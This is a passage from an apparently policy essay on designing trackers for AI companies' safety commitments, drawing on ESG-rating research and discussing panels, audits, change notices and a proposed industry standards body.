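The result depends heavily on who is on the panel. If experts more worried about military AI gave the four events 60%, 5%, 20% and 15% of the importance, the score would fall to 25. The press would still have neglected the pause commitment, but by 12 points instead of 37.

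A mixed panel should set the importance ratings, so that no single group controls them. A good panel would include specialists in catastrophic risk, civil liberties, military law and consumer protection, along with randomly chosen members of the public who have read a briefing. Company employees and the journalists who cover the companies shouldn't vote. Members should rate each commitment when it enters the tracker, before anyone knows whether the company will change it or how the press will react. The tracker should publish every member's ratings, so that readers can recalculate the score using the ones they agree with.

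Dufresne, Fortier-Chouinard and colleagues, in *Weighting Pledge Fulfilment*, propose weighting election promises by their salience. That makes sense if the aim is to judge a government by what voters care about. In a tracker of AI companies' safety commitments it would be circular, because the commitments that people overlook would get little weight for that very reason.

Counting articles also has limits. Editors sometimes have good reasons to publish more articles about a complicated dispute than about an equally important but simple change. Coverage also differs from what people know. Counting how many survey respondents have heard of each event would measure public attention more closely, but only an experiment could show whether attention changes people's verdicts.

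### What company ratings in other fields suggest

Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies on environmental, social and governance matters, but the rating agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

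To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. With these weights they could reproduce the ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
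- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- Weights accounted for only 6%.

On this evidence, people who argue about AI scorecards should look first at how each scorecard measures things, rather than at the weights they often debate. A tracker can make this easier by publishing the quotation and evidence behind every status. The small figure for weights doesn't apply to the salience measure, which compares coverage directly with the panel's weights.

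Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect among professional raters. An agency that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, and this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A commitment tracker could reduce the effect by assigning different subjects to different staff and hiding company names where the text allows it.

In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against making everyone use one standard ESG rating, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, invite firms to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. For AI companies, a good compromise would be for rival groups to share one set of entries and calculate their own scores from it.

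Ratings can change companies' behaviour, though not always where it matters most. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred firms that received environmental ratings. Firms with poor ratings later improved more than the others, especially where improvement was cheap. AI companies may similarly start with the cheapest improvements, such as a better changelog, and leave alone expensive promises such as a pause commitment. The tracker would still show a low strength score after they fixed the changelog.

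There is also a case for covering the whole industry. Sharkey and Bromley found in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* that firms often polluted less when more of their peers were rated, although the relationship depended on the firm and its surroundings.

### Difficulties and possible remedies

Some texts are too vague to check. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles call for "a human-centred approach" to AI. Two staff members should separately write down what would count as breaking such a principle before the tracker gives it a status. If they can't think of anything, or their answers have nothing in common, the tracker should label the principle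 untestable and leave it out of the adherence score. The invented rival with five vague promises would then have no adherence score, which is more informative than a score of 100%.

Secret contracts are harder to track because the tracker's staff can't compare them with a company's published red lines. The staff could mark a red line "cannot be determined" and name the document that would settle the matter. They could also ask the company to let a lawyer with security clearance read the contract and say publicly whether it contains the published restriction. This would confirm only the contract's wording, not whether the military followed it.

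Companies may aim for the score instead of safety. Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives can "hit the target" set by a rating but "miss the point". xAI's later model scored 49% on the honesty test, where the limit was 50%, which might have been a case of this or a coincidence. The tracker could show how close each result was to the limit, and the people running it could ask an outside group to repeat the test with new questions whenever the margin is very small.

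A careless design would also give secretive companies better scores than candid ones. A company that reports on all 20 of its commitments and admits to breaking three would score 85%. Suppose its rival also has 20 commitments, but discloses only enough to confirm that it kept eight. If the tracker ignores the 12 unknown ones, the rival scores 100%. It would be fairer to publish a range, which would be 40% to 100% for the rival and exactly 85% for the candid company. The tracker should also note who revealed each breach, so readers can give companies credit for admitting their own.

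The tracker's funders may have a stake in its ratings. Investors pay for ESG ratings, but credit-rating agencies take money from the companies they rate, so a company can shop around for a favourable agency. An AI tracker should refuse money from AI companies, limit how much it takes from any one donor, and publish its donors' holdings in the companies it covers. Staff may also have a stake in the ratings. Singer and colleagues' report on California's law sets a useful example by disclosing that one contributor now works at Anthropic, an adviser works at OpenAI, and two contributors work at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. A tracker could go further and bar staff from rating a company for a year after applying for a job there.

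Trackers may fail most often because of upkeep. Software can find changes on a large scale. ConductAtlas monitors 59 AI platforms and 9,467 provisions, but its entry for Google DeepMind contains no provisions and is marked "monitoring pending". Software also can't reliably determine whether a new footnote weakens a security standard. Volunteers could help, but Polimeter has moved from crowdsourcing to expert curation, according to Vox Pop Labs' *Promise-tracking reimagined with the Polimeter platform*. The most realistic arrangement is probably for software to flag changes and a small paid team to interpret them, with a university hosting the tracker so that the work doesn't depend on one person. Every entry should show when somebody last checked it.

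### Change notices, audits and a standards body

A tracker can only record what its staff can find out. Three proposals would give them more to work with:

| | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory change notices | Old and new wording, with dates and reasons | A company can still weaken anything it likes |
| Independent audits | Evidence on whether the company kept its promises | An auditor can pass a company with a weak policy |
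| An industry standards body | Common definitions and minimum requirements | Companies would help write their own rules |

Change notices would do the most to address quiet concessions, and they would take little work. California gives companies thirty days to publish a material change to a safety framework. A stronger rule would require companies to give notice before a change takes effect and to show the old and new texts side by side. It would also cover usage policies, red lines and public promises about funding. Critics would then have time to object, and if a company called a new exception a clarification, readers could check that claim against the two texts.

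The law would have to require the notice, because a company can also rewrite a right that exists only in its own terms. In September 2026, Mistral narrowed the circumstances in which customers can object to updates to its commercial terms, according to ConductAtlas.

Audits could settle many of the entries marked "cannot be determined", such as when Google tested Deep Think. But Gallagher points out that audits achieve little if the standards demand little. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it complied, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass. As in the invented scores, a company can adhere closely to a weak commitment.

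An auditor also needs some power over the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. The White House accord has few of these. Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments are voluntary.

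Congress is considering stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on a company for fees or access, though they might depend on an administration that wants the company's products. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which Anthropic could revise its scaling policy seven times at its 2026 pace.

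The proposed standards body began with a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a US-led organisation like FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would turn their earlier voluntary commitments into concrete standards and set qualifications for auditors, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

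Common definitions could help with vague promises. For example, if every member had to define a "material" model update the same way, Google would have found it harder to argue about Deep Think. Common definitions would also make the companies' scores easier to compare.

But the plan leaves out an important part of the FINRA model, which is oversight by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they now intend to proceed without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules. Meta may also stay out. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI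 companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Gallagher prefers the arrangement in financial accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition might produce better tests, but the government would have to stop companies from choosing the most lenient licensed body.

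The companies' own body could still be useful without government backing if it published every standard it adopted and every later change. If it could revise its standards privately, a single change could weaken the commitments of all its members. Under the salience model, the public would be especially likely to miss this.
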